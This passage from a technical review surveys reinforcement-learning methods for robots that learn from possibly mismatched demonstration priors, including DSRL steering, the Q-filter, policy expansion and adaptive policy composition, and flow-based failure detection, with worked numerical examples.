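Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that a diffusion model, unlike a normalizing flow, may not be invertible. In flow matching, this can happen because the computer follows the velocity field in a few discrete steps. Two paths through a smooth field never merge if followed exactly, but large steps can merge them. Suppose the field is v(x) = −4(x − 1), which pulls every value towards 1. Ten steps of size 0.1 shrink each value's distance from 1 to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of what it was, so different noise still gives slightly different actions. With steps of size 0.25, every value lands exactly on 1 after the first step, so all noise gives the same action.

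For an agent that needs −1, there is little practical difference between these two cases. DSRL makes use of the fact that different noise vectors can lead to the same action. It trains one critic on real actions and a second critic on noise, which copies the first critic's value for whatever action the noise produces. Trying an action once then informs the agent about every noise vector that leads to it. On one simulated task, this halved the practice DSRL needed. However, the second critic trains only on noise from the standard bell curve, so its estimates are unreliable for extreme noise, where the agent would need them to find an unusual action.

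DSRL's frozen model outputs only actions like those in its data. Wagenmaker and colleagues count this as an advantage when DSRL learns from a fixed dataset, because the critic never has to evaluate unfamiliar actions. If the demonstrations in that data served a different goal from the agent's, the same property would confine the agent to the wrong behaviour.

Large outputs create another restriction. π₀, a pretrained robot policy, produces 50 actions at a time, each with 32 numbers, for a total of 1,600. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails if it has to choose noise for the whole output of such models, so it repeats one noise vector across the 50 actions. If that vector has 32 numbers, the agent can reach at most a 32-dimensional slice of the 1,600-dimensional output space, even if the model is invertible. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) adds a second learned control,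 over the frozen model's hidden states. This gives the agent another way to influence the output but doesn't guarantee that it can produce every action.

#### What steering can recover from

DSRL works well even with data from unskilled demonstrators. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained separate models on recordings of experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators doing the same simulated task. The models' initial performance differed considerably, but steering was slower only for the model trained on the inexperienced operators' data, which soon caught up. The racing car with a flow prior did much worse when trained on poor human driving, possibly because its score depended on speed, whereas placing an object slowly can still count as a success.

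Steering can also work when a model's initial score is low. On ten tasks with fixed datasets, the frozen models scored between 0 and 3 out of 100. Steering raised one score from 0 to 88 and another from 0 to 53, so those two models must have been able to produce useful actions but rarely combined them. Two other scores stayed at 0, while the best competing methods scored 27 and 16. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that narrow data may leave steering too few actions to choose from, and that they can't yet predict how much steering will improve a given model.

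They also compared steering with RESIP, a residual method, on π₀ in simulation. Steering raised success on one pick-and-place task from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent with about 10,000 samples, while RESIP brought no significant improvement. A residual learner can produce actions outside the model's range, but with sparse reward it must first find a useful change by chance. Steering searches among actions the model is already likely to produce. This restriction is worthwhile when the right actions are among them, as they seem to have been here.

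#### Keeping rare actions available

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose a posterior clone, which widens the prior before it is frozen. Suppose a state allows ten actions, and the recordings visit it 50 times but never use one particular action. In the simplest version of the method, the posterior adds one to every count, so the unused action gets a probability of 1/60, or 1.7 per cent, instead of 0. For robots, they train an ensemble of networks on resampled recordings and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. They then add noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that difference and train a diffusion model on the result.

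In simulation, steering the wider model took about half as many samples to reach 75 per cent success on two tasks. It also succeeded on a set of kitchen tasks where steering an ordinary clone failed.

In another of their experiments, the range of actions available at test time mattered more than wider exploration during practice, which helps explain the improvement. The experiment used best-of-N sampling, which draws several actions from the clone and executes the one with the highest estimated value. On a lifting task, an ordinary clone achieved 68 per cent success. Success rose to 83 per cent when the ordinary clone collected the practice data and the wider clone supplied the actions at test time. It was only 29 per cent when the wider clone collected the data and the ordinary clone supplied the actions.

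The posterior clone becomes less likely to try an action the more recordings there are without it. In the example above, 5,000 visits would cut the probability from 1.7 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Equal noise in every state would keep the action available however many recordings there were. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this simpler option with best-of-N sampling on 16 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the ordinary clone and 55 per cent for the posterior clone. But the recordings suited those tasks. Under a goal mismatch, equal noise might do better, because it keeps actions available even if the demonstrator consistently avoided them.

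### When the needed action is absent

In their work on steering and on posterior cloning, Wagenmaker and colleagues didn't test a task whose essential action never appeared in the data. ExpertGen's agent, which also steers a diffusion model, recovered much of the performance lost to the coverage gaps described earlier, but those gaps required only variations on demonstrated movements, which is easier than opening a gripper that never opens in the recordings.

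The tests of PARROT and CEIP are more direct. The table sets their results beside those for the other priors.

| Prior | Is every action reachable in principle? | Behaviour observed under mismatch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single normalizing flow | Yes, if latent actions are unbounded | Near-zero success at placing after grasping data; stopped at the missing kitchen subtask | Singh and colleagues; Yan and colleagues |
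| VAE of actions or trajectories | Not guaranteed | Compared only on suitable data, where it levelled off early | Singh and colleagues |
| VAE skill prior | Not guaranteed | 0 to 1.67 of 4 subtasks with one missing; SKiLD also did badly without a gap | Yan and colleagues |
| Prior with a learned correction | Only within the correction's limit, if it has one | RESIP barely improved π₀, but the task wasn't a clear mismatch | Wagenmaker and colleagues |
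| Combined flows (CEIP) | Yes, if latent actions are unbounded | About 3.9 of 4 subtasks, with one demonstration of the missing subtask | Yan and colleagues |
| Steered diffusion or flow matching | Not guaranteed | Recovered from poor demonstrations of the right task | Wagenmaker and colleagues |

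## Trials of methods that let a learner set a prior aside

Whether a prior can produce every action matters less if the agent can stop using it. Most methods that allow this compare Q-values, so that the agent follows or imitates a demonstrated action only where its critic gives that action a higher value than the agent's own. The agent could then use kettle recordings to move the arm across the kitchen and ignore them once the arm reaches the microwave. But the critic learns largely from the agent's own experience, which a bad prior can distort.

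### Filtering the imitation loss

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, proposed the Q-filter for demonstrations that may be suboptimal. They train a policy π on reward and add an imitation loss over the recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ):

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The last factor is 1 if the recorded action has the higher Q-value and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in some state the recorded joint velocity is 1 and the learner would choose 0.2. If the critic gives these actions values of 5 and 4, the pair adds a loss of 0.64 and pulls the learner towards 1. If the learner later chooses −0.5 and the critic gives that action a value of 6, the pair adds nothing. The factor is set separately for each pair, so nobody has to decide in advance when to stop using the demonstrations.

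Nair and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to stack blocks, with 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. When the reward came only after three blocks were in place, the agent reached 99 per cent success. Behaviour cloning reached 1 per cent, as did cloning followed by training on reward, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. Removing the filter slowed learning. On taller stacks, where the agent received a reward for each block, the filter had mixed results. They suggest that the more informative reward made the agent rely less on demonstrations, so bad ones did less harm. They ran only two seeds for stacks of four and five blocks.

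These demonstrations contained some dropped blocks, but all of them showed the right task, and Nair and colleagues had discarded more than half of the original recordings because the tower fell. In another task, the arm slides a puck to a target out of its reach. Only seven of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the agent learned about twice as fast as one without demonstrations. It could learn from the failures because hindsight experience replay stores each episode a second time as if its outcome had been the goal. A missed slide becomes a successful demonstration of sliding the puck to wherever it stopped. This repairs a goal mismatch when the policy receives the goal as an input and all the goals are of one kind, such as positions of a puck. It wouldn't help an agent learn to open a microwave from recordings of someone moving a kettle.

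#### When the critic is wrong

Before the agent has received any reward, its Q-values mostly reflect the critic's random initial weights. The filter therefore accepts recorded actions roughly at random, so an arm with kettle recordings would still imitate many of them. Under sparse reward, this phase lasts at least until the first success, and the imitation makes that success less likely.

Good recordings can mislead a critic too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, explain that a critic trained only on good data learns that the demonstrated actions have high values but sees no evidence about the alternatives, so it may rate them just as highly. Their method, normalized actor-critic, changes the update so that raising the value of one action lowers the values of the others. Suppose a state has three actions, all valued at 0, and a recording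 gives one of them a target of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, an ordinary update raises that action to 0.3 and leaves the others alone. The normalized update, at a temperature of 1, raises it to 0.2 and lowers the others to −0.1. (This leaves out a second term, which fits the value of the state as a whole.)

Without other evidence, the agent therefore prefers the demonstrated action, which is sensible for good recordings but harmful for kettle recordings. However, the method expects recordings with rewards, and if those rewards are for the new task, a bad enough reward reverses this preference. Old recordings without rewards can't correct it in this way.

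According to *SCAPE* (2021), the filter's abrupt switching also tends to make the gradients oscillate, which can prevent the policy from converging. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the filter with an imitation weight that falls gradually, and every result with the filter was worse. The paper gives the abrupt switching and the critic's early errors as possible reasons but doesn't separate their effects.

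*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that the imitation loss applies whenever

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) − ε|Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))|

If ε is 0.1 and the learner's own action has a value of 10, the learner keeps imitating any recorded action valued above 9. Small errors in the critic are then less likely to make the learner discard a useful demonstration. But the learner also keeps slightly inferior demonstrations, so the racing car could imitate a mediocre driver for longer than it should.

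### Choosing between two policies

With the Q-filter, imitation still changes the learner's own parameters. An engineer can avoid this by freezing a copied policy and letting the agent choose between it and a separate learner at every step.

Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on recorded transitions and their rewards. They then freeze it and add a new trainable policy. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses action aᵢ with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/α), where α is a temperature. The final agent keeps the frozen policy and can use it in some states and the new policy in others.

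Zhang and colleagues tested policy expansion on 15 simulated walking and maze tasks, with five seeds each. Overall, it outperformed every other method they compared, including direct fine-tuning of the old policy. Performance clearly dropped when they let the old policy keep training instead of freezing it. It also dropped sharply when they discarded the critic trained on the old data, which suggests that choosing by value works much better when the values are informative from the start.

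Misaligned recordings can't supply such a critic. Kettle recordings without rewards provide no critic, and those with their original rewards provide one that assigns higher values to kettle behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tried recordings without rewards, using a cloned policy and a critic trained only online. The agent improved about as much as with the best competing methods, and sometimes more. However, they chose tasks on which the clone already performed reasonably well, so the experiment tested the effect of missing rewards but not of recordings with the wrong goal.

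Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, also keep a separate clone, but their agent always takes whichever proposal has the higher Q-value. They use the same choice to train the critic, whose target is

y = r + γ max{Q(s′, a_clone), Q(s′, a_learner)}

If the clone can open the microwave once the gripper is on the handle but the learner can't yet, the critic already gives the learner credit for reaching the handle, because the clone could take over from there. On the hardest of six simulated tasks, all of which gave a reward only for success, this method performed nearly twice as well as the next best one. Expert human operators provided the demonstrations.

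*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to several agents, notes that early exploration follows the clone wherever the critic rates no other action higher. This default is right for a good clone, but with a clone of the kettle recordings it would fill the agent's early experience with the wrong task.

Always taking the action with the higher estimated value can also prevent an agent from ever trying a good action. Hu and colleagues consider a critic that stores each value separately in a table. If the clone's action has an estimated value of 0.2 and the best action starts at 0, the agent never tries the best action, so the estimate for it is never corrected. Their "soft" version chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the estimated value. With β = 10, the best action would have a 12 per cent chance of being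 chosen, and the agent would soon discover its value. The soft version worked better when the agent observed numerical states. It wasn't essential with camera images, possibly because updating a neural network on one image also changes its estimates for similar images.

A useless clone does some harm even when the agent can reject its actions. If two actions have equal true values and the critic's errors on them are independent with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate is on average 0.56σ too high. This excess enters the critic's target and raises its estimates for earlier states. Hu and colleagues build on TD3, which reduces overestimation by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, but adding the clone's action still gives the agent one more chance to pick an overrated action.

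### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, argue against using any imitation loss, because copying demonstrations is a different aim from maximising reward and can lower long-run performance. Their method, data-guided noise, uses demonstrations only to shape the noise that the agent adds to its actions to explore. Across seven simulated control tasks, they report improvements of up to two- to threefold over earlier methods of learning from old data. The comparison measures how efficiently the agent uses old data and doesn't test how well it withstands wrong data.

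The policy's objective contains no imitation term, so poor demonstrations can't change which policy scores highest. They can still misdirect the search, and how often they do depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the learner's current velocity is 0, the demonstrations show 1 and the task needs −1. Noise with its mean shifted towards 1 would seldom reach −1. If the noise were instead symmetric and widened until it often reached 1, it would reach −1 just as often. Even wrong demonstrations would then help by showing that large movements are worth trying.

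### Adaptive policy composition

Rietz and colleagues designed adaptive policy composition (APC) specifically for flow priors that may be misaligned. It works as follows:

1. Fit one flow to each set of recordings and freeze it.
2. Give each flow its own latent policy, critic and replay buffer. Add a prior-free actor, which has the same parts but acts directly, as if its flow were f(z; s) = z.
3. At every step, sample a latent action from each actor and estimate its value with that actor's critic.
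4. Choose one actor at random, favouring higher values, and execute its action.
5. Use the inverse flows to translate the executed action into every actor's latent action, and add the transition to every buffer.
6. Update all the actors and critics with SAC.

The flows use only pairs of states and actions, so the recordings don't have to include rewards and can be in any order.

#### The selector

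APC chooses actor i with probability

pᵢ(s) = exp(Vᵢ(s)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ(s)/η)

where Vᵢ is the value of the state under actor i and η is the temperature. Suppose a kettle actor has a value of 1 and the prior-free actor has a value of 3. At η = 1, the exponentials are about 2.7 and 20.1, so APC picks the kettle actor 12 per cent of the time and the prior-free actor 88 per cent of the time. At η = 100, the same values give nearly even odds.

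Rietz and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 100 in the maze and found little difference, except that 100 made APC less robust to a wrong prior. This exception arises because the agent loses at most 1 point per step, so with γ = 0.99 the values of two actors can differ by only about 100, ignoring SAC's randomness bonus. At a temperature of 100, even that difference would give the better actor only a 73 per cent chance of being chosen.

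SAC estimates Q-values but not Vᵢ, so APC uses the Q-value of the single latent action sampled from each actor. These estimates are noisy. They also aren't strictly comparable, because each critic estimates the return from continuing with its own actor, although the selector may switch at the next step. If the kettle actor is good at crossing the kitchen and the prior-free actor is good at pulling handles, the kettle actor's critic leaves out the return from a pull that the prior-free actor would add. The critic of Hu and colleagues includes such returns, because its target uses the better of the two policies at the next state.

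SAC's bonus for random latent actions also favours actors with narrow flows. With the maze's α of 0.1, an actor whose flow squeezes both dimensions of force tenfold would earn about 0.46 more per step than a prior-free actor that makes the same movements. This distortion is substantial compared with the penalty of at most 1 per step for not having arrived, though a tenfold squeeze is extreme.

The resulting policy is a mixture of the actors. Its density is

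π(a|s) = Σᵢ pᵢ(s) · πᵢ(fᵢ⁻¹(a; s)|s) · |det ∂fᵢ⁻¹(a; s)/∂a|

where πᵢ is the latent policy of actor i. The equation that Rietz and colleagues print adds the logarithm of the determinant instead of multiplying by the determinant. For the flow a = 1 + 0.1z, this would add 2.3 to the density of every action, however far from the flow's centre, and the total probability would be infinite. The slip doesn't affect their results, because APC draws an actor and then an action without ever computing this density.

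#### Sharing transitions

Suppose the prior-free actor tries a joint velocity of −1 and the microwave door opens. The prior-free buffer stores this action as −1, the buffer for a kettle flow, a = 1 + 0.1z, stores it as the latent action −20, and the buffer for another flow, a = −0.6 + 0.2z, stores it as −2. All three critics learn that the movement was worthwhile, even though the kettle actor would almost never have sampled it.

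This is a practical use of invertibility that Singh and colleagues didn't have in mind when they chose flows. A VAE might have no latent vector for the executed action, and a diffusion model might have many. But an extreme latent action may be of limited use to the kettle actor. Its critic has to generalise from a few values near −20, and the actor can't produce −20 at all if software limits its latent policy to a narrow range. APC can still open the door, since the prior-free actor can make the movement.

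Sharing also lets the prior-free actor learn from whatever the other actors do, so it can improve before it performs well enough for the selector to choose it.

### Results in the maze, the kitchen and the racing car

Rietz and colleagues tested APC in the environments where the flow-prior and imitation-loss agents had failed. They also tested an imitation-loss agent with a Q-filter. The table gives the results with maze recordings aimed at the wrong goal and with poor human driving.

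| Learner | Maze, recordings for the wrong goal | Racing, poor human driving |
|---|---|---|
| SAC from scratch | Learned the task, more slowly than APC | Optimal in about 250,000 steps |
| Flow prior | 0% success after 1.5 million steps | Barely above the human average |
| Imitation loss | 7% success after 1.5 million steps | Above the human average, but slow |
| Imitation loss with Q-filter | Avoided complete failure, much slower than APC | Optimal in about 100,000 steps |
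| APC | 100% success in about 0.5 million steps | Optimal in about 30,000 steps |

In the kitchen, APC learned to open the microwave with recordings of only the other tasks, but like the other methods, it failed on the hinged cabinet without recordings of that task.

The Q-filter can protect a learner by comparing values, without several actors or a flow. In the racing experiment, the filtered agent learned from poor demonstrations in less than half the time SAC needed from scratch. Rietz and colleagues think it was slower than APC because it relies more on accurate Q-values and can't use a trained prior to explore.

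When the recordings were right, APC was slightly slower than the flow-prior agent because it first had to learn which actor was better. It still beat SAC trained from scratch in both the maze and the kitchen. It was much faster than the imitation-loss agent in the maze and slightly slower in the kitchen.

#### Can the wrong recordings help?

Surprisingly, APC beat SAC trained from scratch, although APC's recordings were for the wrong goal. Rietz and colleagues take this to mean that APC can use misaligned priors for exploration. That is plausible in the maze, where an expert heading for the wrong goal still leaves the centre quickly, so the prior-free actor can explore from places it would have taken a long time to reach by itself.

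But APC also trains two actors and two critics on every transition, which might speed up learning even without the recordings. Rietz and colleagues don't report a run with two prior-free actors, which would separate this effect from that of the recordings.

The later maze experiment used the more informative reward, gave APC one to four priors, and ran five seeds. This time, however, APC was slightly slower than SAC from scratch when all the priors were wrong. Rietz and colleagues attribute this to the time APC spent exploring towards wrong goals before its critics learned to avoid them.

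The two results are compatible if purposeful movement helps only when the agent has little else to guide it. When the reward is nearly flat, any actor that crosses the maze efficiently may be better than random forces. A reward for every bit of progress already guides SAC toward the goal, so a wrong prior only wastes time. APC did better against SAC under the less informative reward, which fits poorly with the claim by Rietz and colleagues that an uninformative reward amplifies the harm from misaligned priors.

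When the set included the right prior, adding wrong ones slowed APC but never made it slower than SAC. With equal starting values, APC picks the right actor half the time with one prior and a fifth of the time with four.

### Primacy bias in the selector

To find out which parts of APC matter, Rietz and colleagues trained four versions on the racing task. Each version used either the value-based selector or a learned one, and its actors either shared transitions or learned only from their own. The learned selector was another SAC agent, trained on the same environment reward to choose an actor in each state. Only the complete method, with value-based selection and sharing, consistently reached the optimal return.

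The learned selector settled on the prior-based actor too early. At the start of training, this actor imitates a mediocre human, who drives much better than an untrained network, so the selector earns higher returns by choosing it and soon rarely chooses anything else. In the episodes that Rietz and colleagues plot, the learned selector without sharing relied heavily on the prior-based actor and earned poor returns, while the complete method drove faster by using the prior-free actor.

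Rietz and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, in which a learner overfits its early experience and then learns poorly from later experience. Lack of practice could produce the same behaviour. Without sharing, the prior-free actor improves only when the selector uses it, so a selector that doesn't choose it may be correct to rate it as the worse actor. Sharing removes most of this problem, but the learned selector still fell short with it, so uneven practice can't be the whole explanation. Once the selector has stopped choosing the prior-free actor, it also gets little evidence that the actor has improved.

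The value-based selector has no separate preferences, so the prior-free actor becomes more likely to be selected as soon as shared transitions raise its Q-values. Without sharing, this selector also fell short, because most of the experience went only to the prior-based actor.

Resetting the learned selector halfway through training would help distinguish the causes. If the selector then switched to the prior-free actor, overfitting to early experience had probably kept it from switching before. If it returned to the prior-based actor, the prior-free actor was probably still worse. The experiment used only one prior in one environment, so it doesn't show how the selectors compare when there are several bad priors.

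### Many wrong priors and no reward

Rietz and colleagues concede that the method is weak when many priors are badly misaligned and the agent is rewarded only on success. Until the agent first succeeds, the selector has no real differences in value to base its choice on.

Suppose APC has four wrong flows and a prior-free actor. Before the first reward, all five actors have equal values, so APC picks each one a fifth of the time. If opening the door requires the prior-free actor to stay in control for 20 consecutive steps, the chance that such a run starts at any given step is 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The chance of at least one such run in a million steps is about one in 100 million. With one wrong flow instead of four, the chance that a run starts at any given step is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

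Frequent switching can also cancel progress in tasks that don't need an unbroken run. Suppose the prior-free actor moves the joint at the required velocity of −1, while all four flows move it at 1. The average velocity is then 0.6 in the wrong direction. With only one wrong flow, the average is zero. Flows that push in different directions would interfere less because they would partly cancel each other out.

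Real critics' estimates contain errors, so they don't tie exactly. At a low temperature, the agent's choice of actor depends on these errors. If η is 0.01, a difference of 0.05 caused only by error makes one actor about 150 times as likely to be chosen as another. The agent might then stay with the prior-free actor for long enough to succeed, or stay just as persistently with an actor that has a wrong prior.

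A simple remedy would be to keep the chosen actor for a whole attempt while the values are close. The prior-free actor would then control about one attempt in five from start to finish, and the agent would explore at a fifth of the rate of SAC from scratch instead of almost never. One method that Zhang and colleagues compared with policy expansion keeps the old policy in control for a random number of consecutive steps. It did worse overall than choosing at every step, but it didn't use Q-values to decide when to start, and the old policies were relevant to the tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether longer commitments would help when every prior is wrong.

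Rietz and colleagues call their weak case contrived and unlikely in practice, and they didn't test it. Their maze trials with a nearly flat reward used one wrong prior, and their trials with several wrong priors used the more informative reward. An engineer could easily create this case, though, by using a library of old robot recordings, none of which shows the new task, and rewarding the robot only for success. Encouragingly, the agent succeeded with one wrong prior and a nearly flat reward, so near-ties don't always stop it. But the calculation suggests that this robustness could disappear quickly as the number of priors grows.

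### Computing cost

APC trains a complete SAC agent for every prior and another for the prior-free actor, so its training computation grows in proportion to the number of actors. With four flows, each environment step needs about five times as much training computation as plain SAC, plus the computation to run the flows and their inverses. The racing task used only two actors. If each actor's update takes as much computation as one of SAC's, the 30,000 steps that APC needed took about as much as 60,000 steps of SAC, far fewer than the 250,000 that SAC required.

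To reduce computation, Rietz and colleagues suggest training one shared critic and updating only the selected actor. A shared critic that evaluates real actions would also put all the actors' values on the same scale. Updating only the selected actor is riskier because it could bring back the uneven training that sharing transitions was meant to prevent.

### Priors learned from the agent's own experience

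Two methods from 2026 avoid old demonstrations. In July, Gao and colleagues presented Expert Behavior Prior, which trains a VAE on the agent's replay buffer during online learning. The VAE learns to reconstruct past actions, with an extra term that favours those with high Q-values. In each state it generates several candidate actions, and the agent moves towards the one the critics rate highest. The prior therefore changes as the agent improves.

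In September, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, added a gradual version of the Q-filter. Critics guide the VAE, and the VAE's best action ã then guides the learner, which makes the distillation two-way. The strength of this guidance is

ζ = η · max(Q(s, ã) − Q(s, π(s)), 0) / (m + c)

Here m is the average of the maximum in the numerator over the current batch of states, c is a small constant, and η is now the overall strength of the guidance. If three states have advantages of 2, 1 and −3, the negative one counts as zero and the average is 1, so the weights are 2η, η and zero. The learner ignores generated actions that look worse than its own, and the weight does not jump when the two values cross.

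Dividing by the average keeps the weights almost the same even if the positive advantages shrink from 2 and 1 to 0.002 and 0.001, as long as c is much smaller still. The weights therefore don't fade as the learner catches up, and tiny errors in the critic can receive as much weight as real advantages did earlier. The pull on the learner may still weaken, because the loss that ζ multiplies also depends on how far apart the two actions are.

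Neither method starts from recordings of another task, so its ordinary training doesn't test recovery from mismatched demonstrations. Both avoid goal mismatch because the agent collects all its data while pursuing the current reward. But they also lose the main benefit of demonstrations, because before the first success on a sparse-reward task, the replay buffer contains no good actions for the VAE to learn from and the agent has to find them by itself.

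A prior built from the agent's own actions can't make up for experience the agent never had. The July paper gives an example from a toy environment with positions from 0 to 1,000, where the highest rewards lie around 800. Both Expert Behavior Prior and TD3 stopped exploring beyond that region, and their value estimates between 900 and 1,000 were wrong.

Adding kettle recordings to the replay buffer at the start of training would test how either method handles misaligned demonstrations. The VAE would at first generate kettle movements along with the agent's own, and the learner could reject the kettle movements only once its critic had learned that they don't open the microwave.

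## Studies of whether misalignment can be detected

A learner that compares Q-values has to practise with a bad prior before it can reject that prior. Engineers would avoid some of this practice if they could detect the problem in the demonstrations before training, or at least early in training. Whether they can detect it depends on what is wrong with the demonstrations.

### What the recordings can't show

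Recordings of an expert moving a kettle are aligned if the new task rewards moving the kettle and misaligned if it rewards opening a microwave. A measure computed only from the recorded states and actions gives the same score in both cases. To detect a goal mismatch, an engineer also needs some information about the new task, such as its reward, a description of the goal or a demonstration.

Some natural measures would even favour the wrong demonstrations. An expert who always moves the kettle the same way would score highly for consistency, but that consistency produces a narrow flow that is hard to escape.

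The recordings can reveal other faults, such as gaps in coverage. An engineer can find these by measuring the distance from each state the robot meets to the nearest recorded state, much as a Gaussian process does when computing its variance. But only the task determines whether a gap matters, so recordings with no states near the light switch are fine for a robot that has no reason to go there.

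An engineer can also look for inconsistent demonstrators by comparing the actions recorded in similar states. A wide spread of actions may mean that the demonstrator was clumsy or that there were two good ways around an obstacle. The engineer needs to know how the attempts turned out to tell which.

### Flow likelihood as an alarm

A normalizing flow computes a probability density, so a simple alarm could go off when the density falls below a threshold. What the alarm detects depends on which density it uses.

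A flow prior gives the density of an action in a given state, p(a|s). Under a goal mismatch, an alarm triggered by low density would stay silent while the agent was failing and sound when it began to succeed. The agent begins by drawing its actions from the flow, so nearly all of them have a high density. With the flow a = 1 + 0.1z, the log-density is highest at the kettle velocity of 1 and lower by 200 at −1, the velocity that opens the microwave.

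A flow fitted to states measures whether the situation is familiar, which could reveal a coverage gap. But flows have a poor record at this too. Researchers working with images found that a flow can give a higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to its own training data. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) cites an older paper on the problem, *Why normalizing flows fail to detect out-of-distribution data*.

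This can happen because typical noise vectors in high dimensions lie far from zero, where the noise density peaks. Suppose a flow maps each input to 1,000 noise values. Each value adds 1 on average to the squared length of the noise vector, so a typical training input maps to a vector with a squared length of about 1,000 and a log-density about 500 below the peak. A strange input that mapped close to zero would have a higher noise density than practically all the training data. The Jacobian term can also inflate the density, because training does not control how the flow stretches space where there are no data.

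#### Predicting when a robot will fail

Several recent studies use flow densities to detect when a robot trained by imitation is about to fail. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fit a flow to the image features and robot states from successful demonstrations. They compare the log-density of the current observation with a second score, logpZO. Computing the log-density requires an integral that is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For logpZO, the flow maps the observation to noise, and the score is the squared length of the result. Omitting the Jacobian term removes one source of error, but a strange observation that maps close to zero still gets a normal score.

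Xu and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs. At each moment in the task, they compute the average score and a band around it wide enough to contain most of those runs. The alarm goes off when the score leaves the band. This method, conformal prediction, is designed to limit false alarms during successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch. They report that logpZO did best among the scores they tried, and that their method detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors.

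Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, report detection rates for a flow on two tasks, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. Their system tracks the positions of the objects and the robot's gripper, and a neural network summarises how these move relative to one another. They compared three scores. The first two are the flow density of the summary and the network's error in predicting where the objects will go next. The third, TPC, needs no training and measures how far each object strays from the expert's trajectories and whether the objects move together as they did in the demonstrations.

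| Score | Waste sorting: failures caught | Waste sorting: normal steps passed | Table setting: failures caught | Table setting: normal steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow density | 70.2% | 80.3% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Prediction error | 81.8% | 79.9% | 83.6% | 92.4% |
| TPC | 47.7% | 96.8% | 92.3% | 97.1% |

The flow's rates are respectable, but it would raise many false alarms. If one step in ten belonged to a failure, only about 28 per cent of its alarms in waste sorting and about half in table setting would be correct. Its results also varied more between training runs than the prediction score's.

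In a separate comparison on the same two tasks, TPC scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best earlier method, logpZO, scored 0.33. An engineer can't choose a false-alarm rate by setting the tolerance to that number. With a nominal tolerance of 5 per cent, the alarm flagged between 0.2 and 3 per cent of normal steps, and with a tolerance of 99 per cent it flagged only 10 to 15 per cent.

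#### Failure at which task?

These alarms go off when the robot departs from successful demonstrations. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) explicitly defines an alarm as a sign that behaviour has deviated from successful execution, and sets the threshold on successful runs. This definition suits a robot that is supposed to copy its demonstrations, but a robot that was shown how to handle a kettle and has to open a microwave must deviate from them.

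Rolland and colleagues point out a related weakness in monitors that track only movement. They miss cases where the robot picks up the wrong object with a familiar motion. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow to check whether the robot's state and the movement of objects are consistent with the task. This could flag an arm that pushes the kettle when it should be opening the microwave, but the flow would first need to be trained on examples of the microwave task.

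An engineer with even one demonstration of the new task can check for misalignment more directly by computing how probable the demonstrated actions are under the flow prior. None of these detection studies included this check on an agent learning a new task.

### Scoring a dataset before training

Recordings that include rewards can reveal more about quality. In *Expert or not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) look for a score that predicts how well an agent would perform after learning from a dataset, without training the agent. They measure this performance as the average across seven algorithms that learn from fixed data. Their datasets come from D4RL, a public collection of simulated control tasks with recorded data, and range from random to expert behaviour on three walking and running tasks.

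Their proposed score, the Bellman-Wasserstein distance, compares the recorded actions with random ones:

1. Train a critic on the recorded rewards, so that Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a and then behaving like the demonstrator.
2. In each recorded state, sample some random actions.
3. Pair the recorded actions with the random ones so as to minimise the total cost, where pairing a with the random action a′ costs Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖².

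Two small neural networks solve a smoothed version of the pairing problem. The calculation takes about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a full policy.

Asadulaev and colleagues report that this score correlates better with the algorithms' performance than the alternatives they tried, which include the average reward and the average Q-value. But these three measures rank the datasets in the same order within each task, so the average reward would have worked just as well for choosing between two datasets on these tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, all three wrongly rank the "medium" dataset above "medium-replay", although the algorithms averaged 62 with the first and 76 with the second.

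The agreement may arise because the critic's values are much larger than the distances between actions. If a recorded action is 1, a random one is −0.5 and the critic values the random one at 300, the cost is 300 minus the squared distance of 2.25. The distance hardly affects the cost, so the score should depend mostly on the critic's values. This would also explain why the better datasets have higher scores in the paper's results, even though its formula implies that actions far from random should lower the score.

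#### What a quality score can say about a wrong goal

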